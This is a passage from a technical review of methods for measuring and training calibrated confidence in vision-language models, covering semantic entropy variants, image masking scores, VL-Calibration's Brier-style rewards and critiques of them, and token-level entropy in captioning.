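The two studies seem to disagree about self-evaluation. On Gemma 4, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 29% for poor photographs, so the model was usually more confident about these than about clean ones. The AUROC rose to 79% when the prompt asked for a short phrase. The studies also measure different things, since a model can answer correctly from a poor photograph. Self-evaluation may therefore work well for detecting errors, but anyone using it should test it with their exact prompt.

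### When the model reads an ambiguous image too confidently

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (June 2026) offers an explanation for some of the identical wrong answers. It mainly criticises semantic entropy for introducing randomness only when tokens are chosen, by which point the visual embeddings may already favour one reading of an ambiguous image.

The paper tests this on questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly in ViLP, a dataset in which some images contradict what the question suggests. It converts the model's final representation of each image patch into a distribution over words and averages the entropy of these distributions. A low average means the model has a definite reading of the image. Semantic entropy was high for the 20% of images with the highest averages but low for the 20% with the lowest, even though every answer was wrong. Adding slight noise to the images raised semantic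 entropy in the low-average group.

Rephrasing the question also makes answers vary, but this may reflect the model's sensitivity to wording rather than its uncertainty about the answer. The same paper paired several wordings of each question with several altered images and grouped all the answers by meaning. On Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 54% of the answers in a group came from a single wording, and 39% from a single altered image. So when VL-Uncertainty changes both, much of its entropy may measure sensitivity to wording. Some of this difference arises because the image noise was mild. Sensitivity to wording can still be informative, since Liu and colleagues improved GPT-4o's AUROC by averaging over rephrased prompts.

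The paper's remedy keeps the question fixed, adds mild random noise to ten copies of the image and samples one answer for each. It groups the answers, picks the most central answer p_k in each group and calculates

uncertainty = Σ_{k≠j} w_k w_j d(p_k, p_j)

where w_k is the share of answers in group k and d is the distance in meaning. Suppose half the answers are "pouch" and half are "bag", at a distance of 0.2. The uncertainty is 0.10. If the second half were "hat", at a distance of 0.8, it would be 0.40. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

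On A-OKVQA, this method had an AUROC of 78.3% with Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 70.2% for semantic entropy and 75.6% for VL-Uncertainty. Most of the gain came from the noise, which alone raised semantic entropy's AUROC to 76.1%. On ViLP, the gain over semantic entropy depended on the model. It was 11.5 points with Qwen2.5-VL (65.0% against 53.5%) but only half a point with Gemma 3. Neither of the two comparison studies above includes this method.

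### Two ways to read a change in the image

Whether a stable answer is a good sign depends on how much of the evidence remains. A light blur leaves the relevant objects visible. If the answer changes from "bag" to "pouch", the model was close to choosing either, and the change signals doubt. Masking most of the important regions removes the evidence. If the model still says "bag" with the same confidence, it probably took the answer from the question and from what such photographs usually show, and the lack of change signals neglect of the image. (The visual certainty score in VL-Calibration, a training method, also relies on how a model responds to altered images.)

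Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, built a score on the second of these readings. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question, and VAUQ computes the average entropy H of the answer's tokens.
2. VAUQ finds the image patches that received the most attention while the model wrote the answer, and hides a large share of them (60% in the paper's examples).
3. It computes the entropy H_masked for the same answer without those patches, and combines the two:

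score = H − α (H_masked − H)

A higher score means a greater risk of error, and α sets how much weight the image's effect gets. With α = 1, an answer whose entropy rises from 0.2 to 1.0 after masking scores −0.6. If the entropy rises only to 0.3, the score is 0.1, even though both answers had the same entropy before masking.

ViLP provides the best evidence for this interpretation. It pairs each question with some images that match common expectations and others that contradict them. The table shows AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

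| Score | LLaVA-1.5, expected images | LLaVA-1.5, unexpected images | Qwen2.5-VL, expected images | Qwen2.5-VL, unexpected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 83.2% | 48.4% | 68.4% | 44.5% |
| Rise after masking alone | 60.9% | 75.2% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| Both | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.1% | 60.1% |

On unexpected images, entropy alone was slightly worse than guessing, but the rise in entropy after masking was clearly useful. On expected images, a model that ignores the picture can still be right by relying on what is usually true, so ignoring the picture is a poor sign of error. The score could be misleading in other cases too. For example, it may be just as obvious whether a photograph was taken outdoors after 60% of the patches are removed.

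VAUQ is also fast. On ViLP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took 0.73 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 77.0%. Semantic entropy took 7.05 seconds and had an AUROC of 63.7%, while VL-Uncertainty took 13.6 seconds and had an AUROC of 55.6%. With Qwen2.5-VL, VAUQ's AUROC was 64.1%, about the same as the 65.0% that *Visual Semantic Entropy* reports from ten extra answers. On MM-Vet, a general test of combined skills, VAUQ had little or no advantage over the two slower methods with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

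Park and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but users must still choose α and the share of patches to hide. The choice made little difference in one check, where settings chosen on MM-Vet gave 72.3% on CVBench, a test of visual perception, and settings chosen on CVBench itself gave 73.2%.

VAUQ may not need to find the right patches. In the original tests with LLaVA-1.5, hiding the most attended patches gave an AUROC of 77.8%, compared with 75.2% for hiding the entire image and 73.3% for hiding random parts. When Wang and colleagues ran VAUQ on Gemma 4, it detected poor photographs with an AUROC of 87%, but random masks of the same size reached 85%. Entropy without masking reached 79%, so most of the improvement on this model came from hiding part of the image rather than from choosing which part.

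### Asking a second model

Instead of altering the image, a program can have another model check the answer against it. Padhi and colleagues call this grounding. The second model might try to outline the object named in the answer, measure the similarity between answer and image as CLIP does, or judge the answer directly. Its confidence then scales down the agreement among samples:

confidence = agreement × (grounding confidence)^(1/T) + C

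Suppose LLaVA-Med names the lung in all ten answers about a brain scan. Agreement is 100%, but if the second model is only 5% confident that a lung is visible, the result is 15% with T = 1 and C = 0.1. Padhi and colleagues fit T and C on labelled examples.

Grounding with Llama 3.2 Vision lowered the ECE of semantic entropy on VQA v2 from 10.8% to 2.9%. On the medical questions of Slake, a biomedical version of CLIP lowered it from 22.2%, after temperature scaling, to 0.8%. A poor second model can undo the benefit. A biomedical version of Qwen-VL raised the ECE of another agreement score on Slake from 3.1% to 3.8%.

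The very low ECE on Slake may be largely due to the constant C, which the temperature-scaled baseline does not have. If the product is small for nearly every question, C can raise all the confidences to about the model's average accuracy, which lowers the ECE without identifying any errors. Giving the baseline its own constant and comparing AUROC would show how much the second model contributes.

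### Combining embeddings and answers

*FUSE* combines the variety of a model's answers with uncertainty in the embeddings of its inputs. It calls the first epistemic and the second aleatoric, though answers can also vary because a question has several valid ones. For the embeddings, it trains Gaussian processes on CLIP as GroVE does and turns the resulting variances into a first estimate m₀ of the uncertainty u. It also samples 50 answers, represents each by a vector from inside the model, and measures the volume the vectors span, which is larger when the answers are more varied. This measure gives more weight to answers with a low probability under the model.

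The logarithm of this volume, V, gives a second estimate, û = (V − a)/n, where n is the number of answers and a is a known constant. Bayes' rule then yields a weighted average:

u = (m₀/σ₀² + û n²/τ²) / (1/σ₀² + n²/τ²)

Here σ₀² is the variance of the first estimate and τ² is the variance of V. The final score adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty. FUSE uses 500 labelled examples to fit the relationship between embedding variance and error.

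With LLaVA-1.5-13B, FUSE had an AUROC of 88.3% on VQA v2, compared with 84.0% for semantic entropy and 86.2% for UMPIRE, an earlier method that uses only the variety and probability of the answers. On two harder datasets FUSE led UMPIRE by 1.1 and 2.3 points, and its ECE was lower by less than half a point on average. Adding the embeddings therefore helps at most a little. With 50 answers, the weight n²/τ² may be so large that the first estimate barely affects the result. All the results come from one model, and 50 samples per question would be too slow for many uses.

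Using any of these scores means assuming that nobody has tampered with the image. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues tested seven confidence scores, based on token probabilities and internal representations, on four models and three benchmarks. They found that small, deliberate changes to an image could make the scores rank wrong answers above right ones without changing the answers themselves. They did not attack methods that resample answers, so it is unknown whether semantic entropy would be more robust.

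## VL-Calibration: training a model to state its confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence requires no resampling or altered images, but the stated scores are usually much too high. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to state two more accurate scores, one for what they see in the image and one for how they reason about it.

### Stated confidence without special training

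In May 2025, Xuan and colleagues surveyed the stated confidence of ten VLMs. The table shows results for five of them on MMMU-Pro and on two sets of mathematics problems with pictures, MathVista and MathVision.

| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | ECE | MathVista: accuracy | ECE | MathVision: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 4.7% | 50.0% | 24.2% | 56.0% | 11.1% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 17.4% | 48.5% | 38.8% | 52.4% | 32.7% |
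| o1 | 70.4% | 24.5% | 46.7% | 47.4% | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 32.1% | 47.9% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 39.2% | 49.9% | 46.6% | 40.8% | 58.0% |

o3 and o4-mini can work with the image while they reason, whereas o1 reasons only in text. Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. Their results on IsoBench, which presents the same problem either as an image or as text, support this. With images, o3 had an ECE of 3.7% and o1 had 26.5%. With text, the gap was much smaller, at 8.1% for o3 and 10.9% for o1.

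But o3 and o4-mini were the only models in the survey that could reason with images. Both come from OpenAI, which has not published enough about their training to rule out other explanations. The two models' results also differed, with o4-mini's ECE on MMMU-Pro almost four times o3's. On MathVista, o4-mini did only slightly better than Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small model that cannot reason with images (38.8% against 41.8%). A better test would compare the same model with its image tools on and off.

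The MathVista figures may also be wrong. All ten models scored between 42.6% and 50.0% on MathVista, but between 24.9% and 56.0% on MathVision. Xiao and colleagues measured 67.9% on MathVista for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, before they trained it. If the survey marked some correct answers wrong, every overconfident model, including o3, looked worse calibrated than it was.

Two sets of results from 2026 cover newer models, though images play a small part in them at most. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, some of which include images. Scale AI calculates models' calibration error on the exam from their stated confidence, as a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy that gives large errors more weight than ECE does. In February 2026, the error was 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini answered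 45.9% of the questions correctly, so it would have had about the same error if it had given every answer 96% confidence. Wrong answer keys may account for part of the measured error, as an investigation by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

On the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which appears to use no images, Claude Opus 4.6 had a smoothed ECE of only 5.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 11.5%. The same models can therefore look well calibrated on one test and badly overconfident on a harder one, which is another reason to be cautious about o3's 4.7% on MMMU-Pro.

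### Stated confidence and token probabilities

If a model gives access to token probabilities, a user can choose token confidence, stated confidence or a combination of the two. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scores on seven models and six sets of multiple-choice questions. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option's letter or number, and stated confidence was the probability that the model wrote for that option. The table shows results for three of the models on two general benchmarks.

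| Model and benchmark | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 4.4% | 37.6% | 90.4% | 45.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMBench | 5.6% | 9.4% | 88.9% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 7.6% | 6.0% | 91.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 12.3% | 29.3% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMStar | 20.1% | 20.4% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 28.4% | 21.7% | 74.0% | 59.0% |

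Token confidence ranked answers better than stated confidence for all seven models on these two benchmarks and on a third, ConBench. Calibration was more mixed, and stated confidence had the lower ECE for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on all three benchmarks. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) also found token probabilities and agreement among samples more reliable than stated confidence, on three models and three sets of questions.

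Missing confidence statements may explain part of Qwen's poor result. Dang and colleagues assigned 50% confidence to any response that didn't state one. Qwen's accuracy on MMBench was about 88%, so if it had never stated its confidence, this default would have given an ECE of 38%, almost exactly what they measured.

On MMMU-Pro, stated confidence ranked answers better than token confidence for several open models, but these results look unreliable. The paper's precision-recall scores imply an accuracy of about 54% for the small InternVL2.5-4B and only 37% for GPT-4o. They also imply that GPT-4o scored 21% on AI2D's diagram questions, worse than guessing among four options. The program that extracted the models' answers may have mixed up the option labels.

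Dang and colleagues combine the two scores with a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is right. Its inputs are the token confidence, the stated confidence, how closely the two agree, the lead of the top option and the entropy over all options. No input can have a negative weight, so a higher token or stated confidence never directly lowers the predicted probability. Like temperature scaling, the method needs labelled examples.

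The combined score had a much lower ECE but was only slightly better at ranking answers. On MMStar, it cut InternVL3.5-8B's ECE from 20.1% to 7.1% and raised its AUROC from 70.4% to 72.9%. For GPT-4o, the combined score had an ECE of 7.7%, compared with 21.7% for the better of the two original scores, but its AUROC was slightly lower than that of token confidence alone.

A final step shifts all the confidences so that their average equals the model's accuracy. Logistic regression already ensures this on the examples used to fit it, so the shift can help only if it uses the accuracy on other questions. A user would need more labels to measure that accuracy.

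### Why a Brier reward favours honesty

Training can change the confidence a model states. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of stated confidence, so a model receives no penalty for always stating 100% confidence.

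RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced for text-only models in 2025, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

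The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 95% earns 0.43 and stating 100% earns 0.40. The reward also encourages accuracy, because its maximum average, p², rises with p.

The penalty has to square the error. With a penalty of |c − y| instead, the average would be p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which is lowest at c = 100% whenever p is above 50%. Training would then encourage the overconfidence it is meant to remove.

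### Two confidence scores

A VLM can misread an angle in a diagram, or read it correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake. A single confidence score doesn't show whether the reading or the reasoning is in doubt. Xuan and colleagues had tried to separate the two with prompts alone. They asked the model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then answer the question with that rating in view. On IsoBench, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 43.1% to 36.5%, so most of the overconfidence remained.

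VL-Calibration, which Xiao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, trains the model to make this separation. The model first describes the relevant parts of the image, then reasons and answers. At the end it writes a visual confidence v and a reasoning confidence r, each from 0 to 10, which the method rescales to between 0 and 1. The confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

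c = 2vr / (v + r)

With v = 0.3 and r = 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60, so one low score pulls the result down strongly. However, the harmonic mean is not the probability that both parts are right. If the description has a 90% chance of being right and so does the reasoning that follows from it, both are right 81% of the time, but the harmonic mean is 90%. Xiao and colleagues obtained an ECE of 9.8% with the harmonic mean, compared with 10.7% with the geometric mean, 12.1% with the lower of the two scores and 14.5% with the ordinary average. They did not report results for the product of the two scores.

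The training questions have correct answers but no labels that say whether a description of the image is right. VL-Calibration therefore calculates a substitute, the visual certainty score:

1. Compute the model's token probabilities for its description, once with the original image and once with 80% of the image patches masked at random. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. A large D means that the description depends on the image.
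2. Compute H, the average entropy of the description's tokens with the original image. A small H means that the model had little doubt about which words to write.
3. Combine them as S = log D − log H.
4. Standardise S over the training batch and squeeze it into a value s between 0 and 1.

Suppose two descriptions both have H = 0.2, but masking the image changes one a lot (D = 0.6) and the other a little (D = 0.1). Their scores S are 1.10 and −0.69. If scores in the batch have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the values of s are 0.75 and 0.33. VAUQ uses the same two ingredients when a user asks a question, whereas VL-Calibration needs the masked image only during training.

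The full reward adds a term that pulls the visual confidence towards s:

reward = y − 2(c − y)² − 0.4(v − s)²

Training also adjusts how strongly it discourages individual words. If a response earns less than the average for its question, training makes all its tokens less likely. VL-Calibration multiplies this penalty for each token in the description by

1 + 0.1 × (1 − 2s_token)

where s_token is the visual certainty of that token. The factor ranges from 0.9 for the most certain tokens to 1.1 for the least certain, so guesses about the image receive a slightly larger penalty.

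Because of the standardisation, the average of s is always about 0.5, however accurate the model's perception is. The visual confidence therefore measures certainty relative to other training examples and can't be read as a probability. It can also limit the final confidence, since the harmonic mean cannot exceed 0.67 when v = 0.5, even if the reasoning confidence is 1. The reasoning confidence has no target of its own, so training can raise or lower it just to bring the combined confidence closer to its target.

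The weight of 2 can also make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a sincere attempt. If the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, the first two terms of the reward average 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. A sincere answer with a 25% chance of being right therefore averages −0.125, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. With RLCR's weight of 1, the sincere answer always does at least as well. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so the models probably did not learn to answer wrongly on purpose, but the incentive could matter with harder questions or longer training.

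### Results on 13 benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions from ViRL-39K and tested on 13 question sets, most of them about mathematics or science. The next table gives the averages. The rival row shows the strongest of the other methods, which they retrained on the same data. For the 4B model, this was RLCR.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 52.4% | 42.1% |
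| Best rival | 70.4% | 69.4% | 16.7% |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 55.3% | 40.1% |
| Best rival | 73.1% | 67.0% | 17.1% |
| VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 76.4% | 7.1% |

Much of the improvement over the untrained models comes from higher accuracy. If the untrained 4B model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 94%, which would give an ECE of 21% at VL-Calibration's accuracy of 72.7%. The comparison with the best rival is more informative. VL-Calibration cut ECE by about 40% relative to that rival on the smaller model and by almost 60% on the larger one. AUROC also rose by seven to nine points, which matters at least as much because a better overall level of confidence would not raise it.

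The averages combine very different results. The 4B model reached an ECE of 2.6% on questions held out from the training collection, but 33.5% on MMMU-Pro, almost the same as the best rival's 34.0%. On two easier tests, ECE was already low and had little room to improve. It fell from 2.2% to 1.7% on A-OKVQA and rose from 2.5% to 3.5% on the counting questions of CLEVR.

The method also worked on a larger model and on one from another developer. With Qwen3-VL-30B, ECE was 8.2%, compared with 38.8% for asking the untrained model whether its answer was true. With InternVL3.5-4B, ECE was 10.3%, compared with 20.9% for RLCR. Training took about 240 H200 GPU-hours for the 4B model and 1,900 for the 30B model. The extra run with the masked image added about 11% to the training time.

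### What the visual certainty score contributes

Xiao and colleagues added the parts of the method to RLCR one at a time, using the 4B model:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence score | 70.4% | 69.4% | 16.7% |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 68.2% | 16.4% |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Visual target from masking only | 70.9% | 72.1% | 12.4% |
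| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 75.1% | 12.1% |
| Both, with token reweighting | 72.7% | 76.3% | 9.8% |

Asking for two confidence scores made almost no difference by itself. Most of the gain came from the visual target, which combines entropy and masking. Either one alone was enough for most of the fall in ECE, but using both improved AUROC and kept training stable. The model's token entropy collapsed with entropy alone and grew out of control with masking alone.

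Token reweighting lowered ECE by a further 2.3 points, a surprisingly large drop given that it changes some penalties by at most 10%. Xiao and colleagues repeated the testing with five random seeds but do not report repeated training runs, so part of this gain could be due to random variation between training runs.

The amount of masking mattered more. ECE was 18.8% when training masked 20% of the patches and 15.1% at 50%. It was lowest at 80% and rose to 14.2% when the whole image was hidden. Masking too little was therefore worse than having no visual target. Strong blur (10.5%) and random noise (11.0%) worked nearly as well as masking 80%.

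To test the visual certainty score directly, Xiao and colleagues had the untrained 4B model write 1,500 detailed captions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each caption was correct and rated its quality from 0 to 10. The score separated correct from incorrect captions with an AUROC of 74.6%, and its rank correlation with quality was 0.50. The score did better than VL-Uncertainty and agreement among samples, though Gemini's mistakes affect these figures.

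A simpler check was to remove the image altogether. Models often answer anyway. According to The Decoder, a Stanford study found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed descriptions of images that nobody had supplied. Xiao and colleagues used problems from DynaMath, a set of automatically generated mathematics questions, and measured the average stated confidence of the 4B model:

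| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.6% | 69.8% |
| RLCR | 93.7% | 53.2% |
| VL-Calibration | 83.4% | 21.8% |

This is good evidence that the training makes confidence respond to the image. A missing image is an easy case, though, because there is no visual content to mislead the model.

### Learning from comparisons

Stated confidence can also fail to drop when an image is present but poor. In a small test in *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence stayed near its maximum when the images were mildly degraded. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) addresses this problem by training models on pairs of clean and corrupted images. Its method uses two comparisons instead of a numerical target for confidence.

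One compares answers to the same question. For every right answer i and wrong answer j, the loss is

max(0, 0.05 − (c_i − c_j))

which is zero once the right answer has at least five points more confidence. The other compares a clean image with a copy that has noise, blur or similar damage of severity s, between 0 and 1:

max(0, c_corrupted − c_clean + m + αs)

where m and α set how far confidence should fall. The training reward includes both losses along with the usual reward for right answers. The table compares this with training on right answers alone, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions and all levels of corruption.

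| Model | Accuracy, right answers only | with comparisons | ECE, right answers only | with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.8% | 54.4% | 35.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 58.0% | 32.9% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6% | 63.4% | 33.0% | 28.4% |

All three models remained badly overconfident. This is to be expected, because the losses compare confidence scores without constraining how high they are overall. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one satisfies the first loss perfectly, even if only half its answers are right. Used alone, this loss raised accuracy on all three models but slightly raised ECE on both Qwen models.

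A Brier reward needs only right-or-wrong labels. The formula for the average reward shows that a model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is correct. Cui and colleagues avoid numerical targets because a right-or-wrong label is not itself a calibrated probability, but they did not include a Brier reward in their main comparison. They also did not report AUROC, which would show whether training on comparisons improved the ranking of answers by confidence across questions.

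The corrupted images may also have been too easy to test whether confidence tracks image quality. Without the comparison losses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 63.0% on clean images to 61.8% on the most corrupted ones, so a well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence by about one point. The two losses reduced ECE by 5.3 points on clean images and 4.6 points on heavily corrupted ones, so they seem to have lowered confidence relative to accuracy in general rather than taught the model to recognise poor images. Models trained on images with a corruption severity of 0.6 or more were worse calibrated than those trained on mildly corrupted images.

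### Whether confidence depends on the reasoning

A model can be well calibrated on average without checking its own work. It might learn that it gets 80% of simple geometry questions right and state 80% confidence for all of them, including those where it has misread the diagram. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that VL-Calibration and similar methods have this fault.

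They first replaced one part of a response and measured how much the probabilities of the possible confidence scores changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives the share of comparisons on the 4B model in which the divergence was at most 0.1, meaning that confidence barely changed. The ranges cover four sets of mathematics questions.

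| Part replaced | Before training | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The increase for visual descriptions was much smaller on the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

These numbers are weaker evidence against VL-Calibration than they seem. The model that wrote the replacement descriptions was told to stay true to the image and keep the same answer, and confidence should stay the same if both descriptions are accurate. The change in confidence was also measured differently before and after training. The untrained model states one confidence, while for VL-Calibration, Yang and colleagues averaged the changes in two. If a new description changes only the visual confidence, as it should, averaging halves the measured change. The results for replaced answers are more worrying, because a different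 answer should usually have a different chance of being right.

Yang and colleagues also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in the model's reasoning, and compared its confidence just before and after each one. The confidence changed by no more than two points in 78.5% of cases for the untrained 4B model and 49.0% for VL-Calibration. It didn't consistently fall for either model. But they held the final answer fixed, so if the model noticed a mistake and corrected it, confidence in that answer should have risen.

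### Hiding the reasoning

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues masked some of the model's reasoning tokens when it stated its confidence, but left the question, image and answer visible. Confidence fell modestly as the masked share rose from 0% to 75%, but rose again when they masked all of the reasoning. They take this as evidence that the model does not rely on its reasoning to set its confidence.

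The Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS) summarizes these experiments in two numbers. A trajectory here is the full response, including the description, the reasoning and the answer.

TGS-self = average of (confidence with own reasoning − confidence with it masked)

TGS-pair = average of (confidence with a good version − confidence with a flawed version)

For TGS-pair, a large model with access to the correct answers wrote 18,295 good responses. Yang and colleagues then created flawed versions by changing one visual detail, adding one error to the reasoning or replacing the answer. The table gives both scores in percentage points, averaged over ten benchmarks.

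| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 43.2% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| With VL-Calibration | 11.6% | −1.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 40.2% | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| With VL-Calibration | 8.1% | −1.8 | 6.5 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the negative TGS-self score as a sign that calibration training weakens the link between reasoning and confidence. On the 4B model, however, the score is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

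Full masking is also an unnatural test, because in training the model always saw its reasoning before it stated a confidence. With all its reasoning hidden, it may state its usual confidence for similar questions, which is high for a model that is mostly right. With half the tokens hidden at random, the reasoning may look garbled, which could lower confidence. The dip and recovery could therefore occur in a model that does use its reasoning under normal conditions. It would be more natural to have the model judge an answer produced without reasoning, or to train it on some examples with the reasoning removed.

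TGS-self has a deeper problem, because a perfectly calibrated model would score zero however carefully it used its reasoning. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. Without its reasoning, it states 70% confidence for every answer. After reading its reasoning, it states 90% for 60 answers and 40% for the other 40, and its accuracy in each group matches. The average is still 70%, so TGS-self is zero, although the reasoning changed every confidence by at least 20 points. The same happens with any model that is calibrated in both conditions, because its average confidence equals its accuracy in each. The untrained models' positive scores may mean that reading their own reasoning made them more overconfident. Comparing AUROC with and without the reasoning would be a better test.

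TGS-pair avoids this problem by comparing complete responses of known quality. However, the flawed descriptions and reasoning still come with the correct final answer, so a model that can identify the answer as correct would not be expected to lower its overall confidence much. For VL-Calibration, Yang and colleagues sensibly used the separate visual and reasoning scores in these cases. The errors are also subtle, typically changing less than 2% of the words. When another VLM was given both versions side by side, it identified the flawed one only 72% to 76% of the time. Even so, a drop of five to eight points is small, and it was smallest for errors in the visual description, which VL-Calibration's visual confidence is meant to detect.

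The best evidence against VL-Calibration comes from tests further from its training data. Yang and colleagues tried it on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and on parts of MM-Vet:

| Model and test | ECE, untrained | with VL-Calibration | AUROC, untrained | with VL-Calibration | TGS-pair, untrained | with VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GQA | 20.0% | 22.3% | 62.4% | 61.4% | 10.7 | 5.0 |
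| 4B, MM-Vet | 31.7% | 35.2% | 69.5% | 70.7% | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 8B, GQA | 33.8% | 24.6% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| 8B, MM-Vet | 40.5% | 34.4% | 62.9% | 62.7% | 5.3 | 1.0 |

The AUROC gains seen on mathematics and science questions disappeared here, and ECE rose slightly on the 4B model. On GQA, the 8B model's confidence became almost useless for distinguishing good responses from flawed ones. Anyone using VL-Calibration on ordinary photographs should therefore include some in the training data, or at least recheck the stated confidence on them.

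The high AUROC on the original benchmarks also doesn't show whether the model has learned to detect its own mistakes or only to detect hard questions. Sampling several answers to each question would help to separate the two, because the difficulty stays the same. If right answers still had higher stated confidence than wrong answers to the same question, the confidence would have to reflect something about the answer or the reasoning behind it.

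## Token-level confidence: finding wrong words in captions

VL-Calibration's check on 1,500 captions showed that its visual certainty score can rate a whole caption, but the score doesn't identify which word is wrong. Token probabilities might, because a captioning model gives every token in its vocabulary a new probability at each step.

Suppose a model has written "a cat asleep on a" for two photographs, one clear and one dark. The table shows its probabilities for the next word.

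| Next word | Clear photograph | Dark photograph |
|---|---|---|
| sofa | 48% | 48% |
| couch | 47% | 3% |
| bed | 3% | 47% |
| chair | 2% | 2% |

In both cases "sofa" has a probability of 48% and the entropy is 0.89 nats. But for the clear photograph, the model is mostly uncertain about which of two names to use for the same object. If "sofa" and "couch" count as one word, its probability is 95% for the clear photograph and 51% for the dark one. The entropy falls to 0.23 nats for the clear photograph and 0.78 nats for the dark one.

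A list of synonyms would fix this example, but it would not help if the model could also have continued with "large sofa" or "red cushion".

### Uncertainty-aware beam search

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) divides the entropy at each word into a part from words that suit the image and a part from words that would be false. Only the second part relates directly to hallucination, which here means describing something the image does not show. Calculating it requires knowing which words are false, as does the similar split by Liu and colleagues. The second part also misses confident errors, because a false word with a probability of 99% adds only 0.01 nats to it.

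Xiao and Wang therefore used ensembles of five models, trained on COCO, and split the entropy differently:

aleatoric = average entropy of the individual models

epistemic = entropy of the averaged probabilities − aleatoric

If three models each give three possible words a probability of one third, the total entropy is 1.10 nats, all of it aleatoric. If each model instead gives 98% to a different word and 1% to each of the others, the averaged probabilities are the same, but 0.99 of the 1.10 nats are epistemic because the models disagree. When all the models split evenly between "sofa" and "couch", the uncertainty is correctly classed as aleatoric, but when some strongly prefer "sofa" and others "couch", it looks epistemic even though they agree about the object.

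Xiao and Wang tested four types of captioning model, and all four hallucinated objects more often when the entropy was higher. Epistemic uncertainty predicted hallucination better than aleatoric uncertainty did, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.36 compared with 0.13 to 0.30, but it was still a weak predictor. In one example, "motorcycle" had an entropy of 0.58 for an ordinary motorcycle and 4.80 for one covered in vines, though the word was right both times.

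They then used the uncertainty to choose words. Ordinary beam search keeps the B most probable partial captions, extends each by one word and again keeps the best B. Xiao and Wang changed the score to

log p(caption) − λ × (uncertainty of its words)

The table shows the effect on one of the models. Generic captions are ones such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

| Penalty | Objects named | Hallucinated | Generic captions |
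|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic, λ = 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
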